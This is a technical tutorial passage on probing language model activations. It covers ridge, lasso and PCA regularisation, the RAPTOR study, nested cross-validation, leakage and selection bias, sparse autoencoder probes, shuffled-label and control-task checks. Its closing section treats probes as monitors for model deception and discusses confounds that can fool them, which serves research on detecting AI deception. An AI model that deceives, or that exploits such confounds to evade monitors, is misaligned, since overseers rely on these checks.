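Ridge affects some directions much more than others. Let X = USVᵀ be the singular value decomposition that PCA uses, with uⱼ the columns of U and sⱼ the singular values. The fitted values of a ridge regression are

Xw = Σⱼ [sⱼ² / (sⱼ² + λ)] (uⱼ·y) uⱼ.

Ridge multiplies the ordinary least squares fit along each principal direction by the factor in square brackets. This factor is close to 1 in directions where the activations vary a lot and close to 0 where they vary little.

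The effective degrees of freedom are the sum of these factors, plus one for the constant. More generally, they are the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix that turns the training labels into the fitted values. *A Log-Linear Analytics Approach to Cost Model Regularization for Inpatient Stays* (2025), a study of hospital costs, uses this definition. If a label fully determined its own fitted value, its diagonal entry would be 1. For logistic regression, the same formula holds approximately if each example is weighted by p(1 − p), where p is its fitted probability.

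The table shows the factors for three directions with s² equal to 100, 10 and 1. The last column leaves out the constant.

| Method | s² = 100 | s² = 10 | s² = 1 | Effective degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 2.4 |
| Ridge, λ = 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| Ridge, λ = 100 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| PCA, k = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PCA, k = 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

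PCA either keeps a direction in full or drops it, while ridge shrinks all directions gradually. The two can produce probes of similar effective size. Suppose there are 200 examples with 4,096 coordinates each, and all 199 nonzero singular values equal s. If λ is 9s², every shrinkage factor is 0.1 and the probe has 20.9 effective degrees of freedom, about the same as an unpenalised probe on 20 principal components.

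PCA and ridge both favour high-variance directions, but ridge works better when the label lies along a low-variance one. In the earlier two-coordinate example, PCA with one component kept only the topic and lost the label. With 100 examples per class, a λ of 250 halves the fit along the label coordinate, yet the AUROC stays at 0.997, because multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change their ranking and the topic's weight is still tiny by comparison. The AUROC falls only when the penalty is strong enough for the topic's chance correlation with the label to affect the ranking. It is about 0.96 at λ = 2,000 and 0.65 at λ = 20,000.

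### The difference of means as a limit

When λ is much larger than every s², the matrix XᵀX + λI is almost equal to λI, and the solution becomes

w ≈ Xᵀy/λ.

With n/2 examples in each class, adding up the positive activations and subtracting the negative ones gives

Xᵀy = (n/2)(μ₊ − μ₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class averages. The weights shrink towards zero, but their direction approaches the difference of means. With balanced classes, this holds even if nobody centred the data. With unbalanced classes, it still holds as long as the constant is free of the penalty, and n/2 becomes 2n₊n₋/n. Logistic regression has the same limit, since its loss is nearly linear when all the weights are close to zero.

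The difference of means is therefore a ridge probe with the strongest possible penalty. In the two-coordinate example, it has an AUROC of about 0.58, the value that the ridge probe's AUROC falls to as the penalty grows. If the researcher standardises the coordinates first, the limiting probe in the original coordinates is instead the difference of means with each entry divided by that coordinate's variance.

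### Lasso and elastic net

The lasso replaces the sum of squared weights with the sum of their absolute values:

‖y − Xw‖² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

When the features are uncorrelated and scaled so that XᵀX = I, ridge divides every least-squares weight by 1 + λ, while the lasso moves each weight towards zero by λ/2 and stops at zero. If the least-squares weights are 3, 1 and 0.4 and λ = 1, ridge gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0.2, and the lasso gives 2.5, 0.5 and 0. The lasso suits labels that depend on a few features, but when many features each matter a little, ridge is more suitable.

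When two features are identical, ridge gives them equal weights, as *Ridge Regularization* notes. The lasso penalty is the same whether the weight is split between them or all given to one, so which feature the lasso keeps can be arbitrary. The elastic net uses both penalties, λ₁ Σ|wⱼ| + λ₂ Σwⱼ². It splits the weight equally between identical features and still sets the weights of many irrelevant features to zero.

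The lasso's result also depends on the coordinate system. The weight vector (1, 0) has a lasso penalty of 1. If we rotate the space by 45°, the same probe has weights of about (0.71, 0.71) and a penalty of 1.41, although its scores are identical. The ridge penalty is 1 in both cases. In 4,096 dimensions, a weight vector spread evenly over all coordinates has 64 times the lasso penalty of a vector of the same length along one coordinate. A short list of residual-stream coordinates selected by the lasso may therefore partly reflect an arbitrary choice of axes.

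The lasso makes more sense with individually meaningful features, such as those of a sparse autoencoder. Ridge also depends on the choice of coordinates. Although its scores stay the same under any rotation, they change when some coordinates are rescaled relative to others, so standardising the data changes a ridge probe.

### Separate penalties for linear and quadratic features

Scale matters even more when a probe includes squares and products. If a normally distributed component has standard deviation σ, its variance is σ² and the variance of its square is 2σ⁴. A penalty that keeps two-thirds of the fit along the component keeps only 4% of the fit along its square when σ = 0.1, but 99.8% when σ = 10. Changing the units can therefore turn a nearly linear probe into a strongly quadratic one. Principal components within a single probe also have very different spreads, so applying the same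 penalty to all of them hardly shrinks the fit along the square of the first component and almost removes the fit along the square of the last.

Rescaling each component to unit variance before the expansion solves this. If the components are independent and normal, multiplying the products of different components by √2 then gives them the same variance as the squares.

Equal scaling still leaves an imbalance of numbers. On 16 components there are 16 linear features and 136 quadratic ones, so a penalty that halves the fit along all of them leaves 8 linear and 68 quadratic degrees of freedom. Separate penalties,

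λ₁ × (sum of squared linear weights) + λ₂ × (sum of squared quadratic weights),

let the researcher restrain the larger group more. If λ₂ reduces the quadratic factors to 0.1, that group has 13.6 degrees of freedom. As λ₂ grows without limit, the probe becomes linear.

### From quadratic to linear by pooling covariances

There is another route between quadratic and linear probes, which estimates how each class is distributed instead of penalising weights. If the activations of each class are normal, with averages μ₊ and μ₋ and covariance matrices Σ₊ and Σ₋, the log-odds of a positive label are exactly quadratic:

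f(h) = hᵀAh + w·h + b, with A = −½(Σ₊⁻¹ − Σ₋⁻¹) and w = Σ₊⁻¹μ₊ − Σ₋⁻¹μ₋.

If the covariances are equal, A is zero and the probe is linear, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). If both are the identity matrix, w is the difference of means.

Simon and Tibshirani (2011), in *Discriminant Analysis with Adaptively Pooled Covariance*, observe that the covariances are rarely equal, but that there is often too little data to estimate them separately. With 4,096 coordinates, each has about 8.4 million distinct entries. *High-Dimensional Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (2016) therefore mixes each class's own estimate with the pooled estimate from both classes:

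(1 − γ)Σ̂ₖ + γΣ̂.

At γ = 0 the probe is fully quadratic, at γ = 1 it is linear, and in between the curvature shrinks gradually.

Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, adapt this idea to language model activations. For each class they use

(1 − γ)(Σ̂± + Σ̂) + γ (tr(Σ̂±)/d) I,

where tr(Σ̂±)/d is the average variance of a coordinate in that class. They describe linear and quadratic probes as the two ends of this path, with the difference of means at γ = 1.

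That is true only if the two classes have the same average variance. If it is 1 for the positives and 2 for the negatives, the formulas above give A = −¼I and w = μ₊ − ½μ₋ at γ = 1, so the boundary is a sphere and w is not the difference of means. Using the pooled average variance for both classes would fix this. Setting γ = 0 still mixes in the pooled estimate, so the path never reaches a fully quadratic probe.

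Two settings would cover every case, one for pooling the covariances and one for shrinking them towards the identity. With full pooling, this shrinkage gives exactly the same directions as ridge regression.

Curvature also added little in Zhu and Khalili's classification results for a different quadratic probe, a low-rank one trained with the logistic loss. On harmful and harmless prompts, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.997, and quadratic probes of rank 1, 2 and 4 had AUROCs between 0.980 and 0.996. The rank-4 probe was more accurate than the linear one (94.7% compared with 92.9%), but it ranked the prompts no better, so the gain probably comes from where its threshold fell.

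### RAPTOR

If ridge already covers the range from a memorising probe to the difference of means, tuning λ might matter more than choosing a more elaborate method. Gao and colleagues tested this with RAPTOR (Ridge-Adaptive Logistic Probe). They wanted probe directions for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Steering needs a direction that is accurate, changes little with the training sample, and is quick to compute at every layer.

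RAPTOR fits one probe per layer to the activation at the last token. It standardises each coordinate using the training examples and fits the ridge-penalised logistic regression above for 100 values of λ, from 10,000/n down to 0.01/n. It keeps the λ with the highest accuracy on validation examples and refits on the training and validation examples together. Because the loss is an average, RAPTOR reduces λ for the refit by the same factor as the sample grows, which keeps the penalty equally strong relative to the summed loss. It then divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation to get a direction in the model's own coordinates.

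The models were Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma-7B, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, all in their instruction-tuned versions. The six datasets cover sentiment in film reviews, statements about cities, common claims, factual statements (CounterFact), hate speech (HateXplain) and sarcastic headlines. Gao and colleagues compared RAPTOR with four alternatives:

- the same logistic regression with λ fixed at 1/n
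- the difference of means, with the threshold halfway between the class averages
- xRFM, a version of the Recursive Feature Machine described earlier
- Gaussian Concept Subspace (GCS), which models a concept as a distribution of directions.

For three of the models, they measured stability by refitting each probe 20 times, leaving out a random 20% of the examples each time, and averaging the absolute cosine between the resulting directions. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent over all 36 combinations of model and dataset, and the median stability over 18 combinations.

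| Method | Accuracy, best layer | Accuracy, average over layers | Stability, average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 86.6 | 81.9 | 0.90 |
| xRFM | 86.4 | 81.9 | 0.70 |
| GCS | 84.9 | 78.5 | 0.95 |
| Fixed λ | 83.6 | 78.3 | 0.81 |
| Difference of means | 82.7 | 74.7 | 0.99 |

The comparison with the fixed penalty matters most in practice because λ = 1/n is the default in the widely used library scikit-learn. Tuning λ raised accuracy by about three points and made the directions more stable. The default is probably too weak for data with thousands of coordinates. As the Qwen models grew and their activations gained coordinates, best-layer accuracy on hate speech fell from 71.3% to 69.1% and then 68.3% with the default, but rose from 74.1% to 75.2% and then 75.9% with tuning.

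RAPTOR's small lead over xRFM is less certain, because it comes entirely from CounterFact, where RAPTOR was 1.94 points ahead. When Gao and colleagues kept all statements about the same subject on one side of the split, the lead shrank to 0.01 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.59 to 0.61. Both methods scored higher with this split than with the random one, and xRFM gained more. This is probably because the same subject appears in both true and false statements, so a random split causes the error described earlier for matched pairs. A tie is still a good result for a linear probe, since xRFM is a kernel method and slower to train.

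RAPTOR also trained faster than GCS in every setting. The fixed penalty and the difference of means were even faster because neither requires a search over λ.

The stability scores are probably higher than they would be if each refit used entirely new data, because any two of the 20 refits share about 80% of their examples. The score of 0.70 for xRFM is also not strictly comparable with the others, because Gao and colleagues measured its directions in standardised coordinates and the other methods' directions in the original ones.

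### What the Gaussian theory predicts about λ

Gao and colleagues analyse an idealised case to explain why λ affects both accuracy and stability. The coordinates are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and the labels follow a logistic rule along one true direction. The number of examples n and the number of coordinates d both grow, while their ratio stays fixed.

In this limit, the fitted weights have a predictable component of length a along the true direction and another of length r at right angles to it, which is noise. Three equations, solved numerically, give a and r from n/d, λ and the strength of the signal κ. With m = a/r, the accuracy on new examples is

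E[σ(κZ)Φ(mZ) + σ(−κZ)Φ(−mZ)],

where Z is a standard normal variable that measures an example's position along the true direction, and σ and Φ are again the logistic and cumulative normal functions. The label is positive with probability σ(κZ) and the probe predicts a positive with probability Φ(mZ), so the formula adds up the two ways of being right. Probes fitted to two independent samples have a cosine of about a²/(a² + r²), which is 0.5 if a = r and 0.9 if a = 3r.

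The penalty affects accuracy only through m. If λ is too small, the probe fits noise and r is large. In the theory, λ can also be too large, so accuracy can rise and then fall as the penalty increases. Since stability also depends on m, the λ that gives the most accurate probe should give the most stable one too.

The measurements don't fit that last prediction, because the difference of means was the most stable method but the least accurate. The assumption that coordinates are independent and have equal variance can explain the discrepancy. Under that assumption, the difference of means points along the true direction apart from sampling noise. The coordinates of real activations are correlated, so the difference of means can consistently point in a direction that is not the best one.

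Gao and colleagues tested the theory by varying n in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. The predicted and measured accuracies had a median rank correlation of 0.86. This correlation is weaker support than it appears, because they report it for whichever λ made it highest in each combination, and the prediction uses the measured scores of the fitted probe. They also conclude that accuracy depends on n/d rather than on n, but d was fixed within each combination, so n and n/d changed together. The experiment did not test how accuracy changes with λ.

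## Choosing the layer, dimension, degree and penalty

A search over 32 layers, 6 values of k, 2 degrees (linear and quadratic) and 9 penalties covers 32 × 6 × 2 × 9 = 3,456 combinations. Giving the quadratic features their own penalty, also with 9 values, raises this to 32 × 6 × (9 + 81) = 17,280. The best score is partly luck, so researchers need to choose the settings on some examples and test the chosen probe on others.

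### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation does both with a single dataset. An inner loop chooses the settings, and an outer loop measures how well the result works.

1. Assign whole groups, such as scenarios or sources, to five outer folds.
2. Set one outer fold aside as test data.
3. Divide the remaining groups into five inner folds.
4. For every setting and every inner fold, fit the scaling, the PCA, the expansion and the weights on the other four inner folds, then score the probe on the fold left out.
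5. Average each setting's five scores and pick the best setting.
6. With that setting, refit everything from the scaling onwards on all the data outside the outer fold, and score the outer fold once.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the other outer folds and average the five test scores.
8. To get a probe for actual use, run steps 3 to 5 on the whole dataset and refit with the chosen setting.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, writes the final estimate as

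(1/N) Σₒ Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f₋ₒ(xᵢ)),

where i runs over the examples in outer fold o, N is the total number of independent examples, and L is the loss. The probe f₋ₒ comes from a search and a fit that never used fold o. AUROC compares pairs of examples, so it doesn't fit this formula. It is safer to compute it within each outer fold and then average, because probes from different folds may produce scores on different scales.

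The search may choose layer 14 in one outer fold and layer 20 in another, so the estimate describes the whole procedure of searching and fitting, not one probe. If the choices vary widely but the test scores don't, the data don't identify a single best setting, and the choice may not matter much.

With 200 balanced examples, a single 20% test set has 20 positives and 20 negatives, and the AUROC of a chance-level probe has a standard deviation of 0.09. Nested cross-validation tests all 200 examples, which reduces the standard deviation to about 0.04, but it requires 25 × 3,456 = 86,400 fits in the inner loops. PCA depends only on the layer and the fold, so 800 decompositions are enough for every value of k. For linear probes with squared error, the same decompositions also give the solution for every λ.

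Both loops need grouped splits. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) follows this design for classifiers that detect faults in transformers, keeping all runs from the same model and task in one fold. One of its datasets has only 20 model-task combinations, so each of the five outer folds holds about four. The paper reports results for each combination because the spread between folds would mostly reflect which combinations each fold contained.

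### Leaks and what they inflate

A leak lets information from held-out examples influence the fit or the choice of settings. Some leaks do much more damage than others.

| Leak | Effect |
|---|---|
| Scaling or PCA computed on all examples | Usually a small change in the score |
| Features or directions chosen with all the labels | Can make random labels look predictable |
| Near-copies on both sides of an inner split | Favours weak penalties and large k, which makes the final probe worse |
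| Reporting the winner's inner score as the result | Inflates the result by the luck of the search |
| Comparing many probes on the test set and reporting the best | Inflates the test score in the same way |
| Setting the threshold on the test set | Inflates accuracy and F1, but not AUROC |

*Highly Adaptive Principal Component Regression* (Wang, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) reports a mild form of data leakage in choosing the penalty λ. The method builds a very large set of step-function features, compresses them with PCA, and fits a ridge or lasso regression. To choose λ, the researchers compute the PCA once on the full training sample and reuse it in every fold. They call this tuning rule "not fully honest", but recomputing the PCA in each fold would have taken much longer, and their preliminary comparisons showed only minor differences. The leak can affect which λ they choose, but their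 reported test errors come from a separate 20% of the data.

Since PCA uses no labels, this leak cannot create a signal where there is none. If coin tosses decide the labels, the held-out labels are unrelated to both the components and the fitted weights, so the expected AUROC is still 0.5. With real labels, the leaked components may fit the held-out activations slightly better than new ones.

Wang and colleagues also choose the number of components, k, by training error, after choosing λ separately for each k. This is riskier than the shared PCA because, at a fixed penalty, the training error cannot rise as k grows. Their method therefore depends on the penalty to prevent overfitting.

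Choosing features with the labels is far more harmful. Suppose a dataset has 200 examples with random balanced labels and 4,096 unrelated coordinates, and we keep the 20 coordinates that correlate most strongly with the labels in the full dataset. Their correlations will average about 0.22 in absolute value by chance. A probe that adds up these 20 coordinates, with signs fitted in each training fold, will have a cross-validated AUROC of about 0.92 but an AUROC of 0.5 on new data. The chosen coordinates correlate with the held-out labels because we used those labels to choose them.

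*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this leak by repeating feature selection and standardisation in each of five folds when choosing among six penalties. It selects up to 100 autoencoder features by how much they reveal about the label.

### The luck of the search

Suppose 50 probes all perform at chance, and a researcher compares them on 100 balanced validation examples. Each probe's accuracy has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best probe should score about

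50% + 2.25 × 5% ≈ 61%.

Its expected AUROC is about 0.63. If all 3,456 settings were independent and useless, the best accuracy would be about 68%.

In practice, different settings have correlated validation errors, because neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream and probes with similar penalties rank examples almost identically. If every pair of settings has correlation ρ, the expected gain from luck is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, the best of 3,456 useless probes scores about 56%, compared with 68% if the errors were independent. Luck also matters less when settings really differ, since a clearly better layer will score highest on almost any sample.

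The measured bias from choosing a layer by its test accuracy is often small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes at 12 layers per model and divided the words into three folds. For each test fold, it chose the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two. Picking the layer with the highest test accuracy would have raised the result by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. This comparison may slightly misstate the bias, because the probes used to choose the layer were trained partly on the test fold.

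*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) probed 11 models for whether an answer is correct and compared ordinary with nested cross-validation on two of them. The AUROCs differed by 0.005 for Qwen2-7B and by 0.026 for GPT-2-Large, in opposite directions. Selection bias should raise the ordinary cross-validation score on average, so the opposite signs suggest that much of the difference was noise.

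An untouched test set is still necessary despite these results. A researcher with 100 examples of a weakly represented state doesn't know in advance how correlated the settings are or how much they really differ. The search also usually goes beyond the formal grid, because someone who changes the pooling or rewrites the prompts after seeing a disappointing score is trying more settings. Some choices come from earlier projects. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, for example, took three of its layers from previous work on the same model. If that work used any of the same questions, the choice of those layers is part of the search too.

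Bajwa and Poesio limit this problem by choosing the layer using only training data. They take the earliest layer at which a difference-of-means probe reaches its highest cross-validated AUROC, then test five kinds of probe at that layer on separate datasets. Using one simple probe keeps the search small, but its best layer may not be the best for the other four. As a check, they also plotted a logistic regression curve.

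### Grid search, generalised cross-validation and restricted maximum likelihood

Grid search tries every combination of listed values and refits the probe for each. It works with any loss, any kind of probe and any grouping of the data, but each added setting multiplies the number of fits. For ridge regression, there are faster ways to choose λ.

One is to leave out a single example at a time, which for ridge regression takes no refitting. If ŷᵢ is the fitted value for example i and Sᵢᵢ measures how strongly its own label affects that value, the error after leaving it out is (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − Sᵢᵢ). Generalised cross-validation (GCV) replaces each Sᵢᵢ with the average, which is the effective degrees of freedom df divided by n:

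GCV(λ) = [(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²] / (1 − df/n)².

The best λ is the one with the lowest GCV value. Suppose that with 200 examples, a strong penalty gives a training error of 0.50 with 20 degrees of freedom, and a weak one gives 0.20 with 100. Their GCV values are 0.50/0.9² = 0.62 and 0.20/0.5² = 0.80, so the strong penalty is better by this measure despite its higher training error.

Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) starts from a statistical model instead of prediction error. It assumes that the weights are random draws from a normal distribution with variance σ²/λ and that the labels contain noise with variance σ². The part of the labels that lies along the j-th principal direction should then have a variance of

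σ²(1 + sⱼ²/λ),

where sⱼ is the singular value from the PCA. After removing the constant, REML picks the λ and σ² that make the observed labels most likely. If the labels line up mainly with high-variance directions, it chooses a moderate penalty. If they are spread evenly over all directions, as random labels tend to be, it chooses a very strong one. Yes-or-no labels are not normally distributed, so for them this is only an approximation.

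Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, uses these methods in the Manifold Probe, where a grid would be costly. A linear probe for release dates would predict the year itself. The Manifold Probe instead searches for functions of the year that a linear probe can predict, such as a curve that is high in the 1970s and low elsewhere. If zᵢ is the year and xᵢ the activation, it minimises

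Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz.

The last term penalises wiggly functions. The method requires f to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the training data, since otherwise setting f and w to zero would be a perfect solution. It then searches for more functions, each uncorrelated with those already found. Each function has its own two penalties, so trying nine values of each with five-fold cross-validation would take 405 fits per function.

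Modell avoids this by alternating between two ridge problems, solving for w with f fixed and then for f with w fixed. In each step, Modell chooses the penalty by GCV or REML, using Newton's method without refitting. Modell proves that, under mild conditions, the alternation reaches the best solution for fixed penalties. The proof doesn't cover penalties that change at every step. Each step also treats the other's output as fixed data, even though earlier steps adjusted it to fit.

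Held-out results are therefore still necessary. Modell used REML on activations from Llama 2 7B for 29,503 songs, films and books and for 17,381 places in the United States, and held out half of each dataset. For the places, the best learned function was more predictable on the held-out half than latitude or longitude. Modell warns that the method may need tens of thousands of examples for the largest models, and suggests applying PCA first when fewer examples are available.

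GCV and REML, in their usual form, treat the examples as independent. If a dataset contains paraphrases, GCV will therefore tend to choose too weak a penalty. Modell's prompts may have a similar problem, because they name the creator, as in "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", and songs by one artist often have similar dates. For grouped data, cross-validation that leaves out whole groups is a safer way to choose λ.

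### Choosing the simplest adequate setting

When several settings score almost equally well, the top-scoring one is often needlessly complex. The one-standard-error rule picks the simplest setting whose average score is within one standard error of the top average. The standard error is the standard deviation of the top-scoring setting's fold scores divided by the square root of the number of folds.

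For example, suppose k = 50 has AUROCs of 0.88, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.94 in five folds. The mean is 0.91 and the standard error is 0.01, so the cutoff is 0.90. If k = 20 averages 0.905 and k = 10 averages 0.895, the rule gives k = 20. The rule is rough because the folds share training data, which makes their scores less independent than the standard error formula assumes. It also requires an order from simple to complex, which exists for k, the degree and the penalty but not for layers.

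Publishing the whole sweep, rather than only the best setting, shows readers how much the choice matters. Modell plots the held-out results for every layer. They improve through the first half of the network and then level off, so the choice among the later layers hardly matters. Cho and colleagues found a larger effect when they varied the number of directions in partial least squares, a method that finds directions that vary together with the label. GPT-2's AUROC fell from 0.76 with 3 directions to 0.62 with 32.

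AUROC peaked between 2 and 8 directions for every model in their sweep, and they conclude that the signal has that many dimensions. But the number of labels also affects where the peak falls. Additional directions chosen with limited labels fit more noise, so AUROC can fall even if those directions contain some real signal. Repeating the sweep with more labels would show whether the peak moves.

### *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*

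The same principles apply to choosing between entire methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests whether researchers who already have ordinary probes would do better by also trying probes on sparse autoencoder features. It uses 113 binary classification datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. The experiments mainly use last-token activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and the core ones are repeated on Llama-3.1-8B.

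The ordinary toolkit contained five methods: logistic regression with a ridge penalty, PCA followed by unpenalised logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Each had ten candidate settings. PCA regression could keep between 1 and 100 components. The autoencoder probes used logistic regression with a lasso penalty, fitted to the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the classes.

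How they chose settings depended on the number of training examples:

| Training examples | Selection rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Highest AUROC on the training examples themselves |
| 4 to 12 | Cross-validation that leaves out two examples at a time |
| 13 to 128 | Six-fold cross-validation |
| More than 128 | One split, with 80% for fitting and 20% for validation |

They then chose the method with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its AUROC on a separate test set, which had 1,945 examples on average. They did this once with the five ordinary methods and once with the autoencoder probes added. The difference between the two test AUROCs shows how much the added probes help when the method is chosen without seeing the test labels.

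With plentiful, balanced data, this procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. Among the ordinary methods, logistic regression on all the coordinates most often had the highest test AUROC, ahead of PCA regression and the nonlinear methods. Kantamneni and colleagues also varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positives from 5% to 95%. The autoencoder probes did not meaningfully improve results on average at any of these settings. They also did not beat logistic regression when up to half of the training labels were flipped.

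The results with very few examples are less informative about selection, because validation scores are little help in choosing between methods when nearly all of them score perfectly. Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the autoencoder probes. Searching over more candidates also makes it more likely that the chosen one scored well by chance. This could explain some of the slight losses, but not all of them, because the autoencoder probes also did worse in direct comparisons.

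Kantamneni and colleagues chose the autoencoders and the number of features using test AUROCs, which leaked a little information from the test set into the selection. This could only have helped the autoencoder probes, so it does not weaken the negative result.

They also show how a weak baseline can create an apparent gain. Autoencoder probes beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets in the original setup, which used only the last token. On a sample of 60 datasets, their win rate rose to 19.6% when they took each feature's maximum over all tokens. It fell to 8.7% after attention probes, which can also use all tokens, were added to the ordinary methods.

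Autoencoder features were more useful for inspecting data. One feature helped reveal a flaw in a set of human and ChatGPT texts, where the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. But Kantamneni and colleagues also found this flaw with logistic regression, by looking at which tokens in other text scored highest.

Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels first published a post with the subtitle "Absolutely something!", then later added a note that their results were now substantially more negative. In the discussion of their follow-up post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a reader objected that using one layer for every task was unfair, because a concept might correspond to a few autoencoder features at another layer, while an ordinary probe can use many weak signals at the wrong one. Someone who replied accepted the point in principle but expected little difference. Another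 reader argued that even a perfect autoencoder might do worse than ordinary probes in this comparison and still be valuable for discovering features nobody had thought to look for.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared eight autoencoder designs and found no significant improvement in newer ones. The later *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports a larger gain from a new design on Qwen3-8B, where the average score of single-feature probes rose from 0.667 to about 0.81. It compares autoencoders with each other, so it doesn't establish that either beats a ridge probe on the full activation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, compares the negative result with two studies that had more success in classification. It concludes that the findings need not contradict each other, because the studies differ in pooling, features, classifiers and baselines.

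### A decision table

The most useful way to test any extra step is to compare the same probe with and without it on the same folds. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses this design to measure what hidden states add to a predictor that already has five groups of other features. Both versions use the same preprocessing within each fold.

Comparing results fold by fold is also more sensitive than comparing separate averages. If adding a step changes the AUROC in five folds by 0.01, 0.02, −0.01, 0.03 and 0.01, the average gain is 0.012 with a standard error of 0.007. A reasonable minimum is to keep the step only if its average gain exceeds the standard error, and to require a larger gain when the step adds many coefficients or settings.

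The table applies this rule to the choices covered so far. All the comparisons belong in the inner folds, split by group, because deciding which steps to keep is part of the search. The outer folds measure the result of the whole sequence.

| Step | Compare with | If there is no clear gain |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a linear ridge probe on all coordinates, at one middle layer with mean pooling, and tune λ | Difference of means | Use the difference of means |
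| Search the other layers | The middle layer | Keep the middle layer |
| Try last-token or attention pooling | Mean pooling | Keep mean pooling |
| Reduce the activations to k components | The ridge probe on all coordinates | Keep all coordinates, unless storage or speed matters |
| Add squares and products of k components, with their own penalty and a fresh search over k | The best linear probe so far, even if it uses all coordinates | Stay with the linear probe |
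| Try low-rank products, a kernel or autoencoder features | The best probe so far, with equal effort spent on tuning it | Leave them out |
| Combine several layers | The best single-layer probe | Use one layer |

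## Checking what the probe has detected

If a deception probe reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on its outer test folds, that score could support three claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The label can be predicted from the activations | A held-out score that luck and leaks cannot explain |
| The model represents the state | Controls showing that the score doesn't come from the probe's own learning or from features that merely accompany the state |
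| The model uses that representation | A change to the representation that alters the model's behaviour as expected |

For a monitor, only the first claim has to be true, but it must also hold on the data the monitor will run on. The second claim also depends on whether the label is a good stand-in for the state.

### Shuffled labels

To test the first claim, researchers shuffle the labels at random and rerun the whole procedure, including the search over settings. The AUROC should average 0.5 over many shuffles, and a clearly higher average indicates a leak. The shuffled runs also give a p-value,

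p = (1 + number of shuffled runs scoring at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffled runs).

If none of 999 probes trained on shuffled labels scores as high as the probe trained on the real labels, p is 0.001. When paraphrases share a label, the shuffle has to keep each group of paraphrases together and assign the whole group one label.

Ridge regression makes label shuffles fast. With λ fixed, the held-out scores are a fixed matrix times the labels, so each shuffle requires one multiplication instead of a new fit. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reports timings for 1,000 texts per class and 2,048 coordinates. After 6.5 seconds of preparation, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds, compared with a projected 1.9 hours for refitting the probe each time.

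Shuffling breaks the labels' link to everything else, including any confound, so a probe that only measures text length will pass the test. A stricter version shuffles labels only among examples with the same value of the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Early states work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. After shuffling labels only among states at the same position, the control AUROC was lower than the real AUROC for all 50 probes in the main analysis. The average difference was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

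If the system prompt fully determines the deception label, shuffling labels among replies with the same prompt leaves every label unchanged. The real and control scores are then identical, which is correct because these data can't be used to distinguish deception from the instruction to deceive.

### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines whether part-of-speech probes detect grammatical information in a model's activations or memorize a tag for each word. It uses ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates the widespread use of transformers, and 45 tags such as "singular noun".

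Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps wherever it appears. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences, unlike shuffled labels, but only by memorising the tag for each word. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units had a selectivity of 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn random tags almost as well.

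Making the probes smaller reduced their accuracy only slightly. With 10 hidden units, the network scored 97.2%, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. The linear probe, with its weight matrix restricted to rank 10, scored 97.0% with a selectivity of 33.0. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, was then the most popular way to regularise such probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

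For a state such as deception, the control task needs to assign random labels to something other than words. A researcher could give each scenario or system prompt a random label, then test the probe on new texts with the same scenarios or prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* includes a control of this kind, with one random label for each position in the reasoning.

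A probe can have high selectivity without detecting the intended property, so Barez and colleagues go too far in taking it as a sign that the representation encodes that property. If every deceptive text is longer than every honest one, a probe that detects only length will have high selectivity, because it will get all the real labels right and do no better than chance on random ones.

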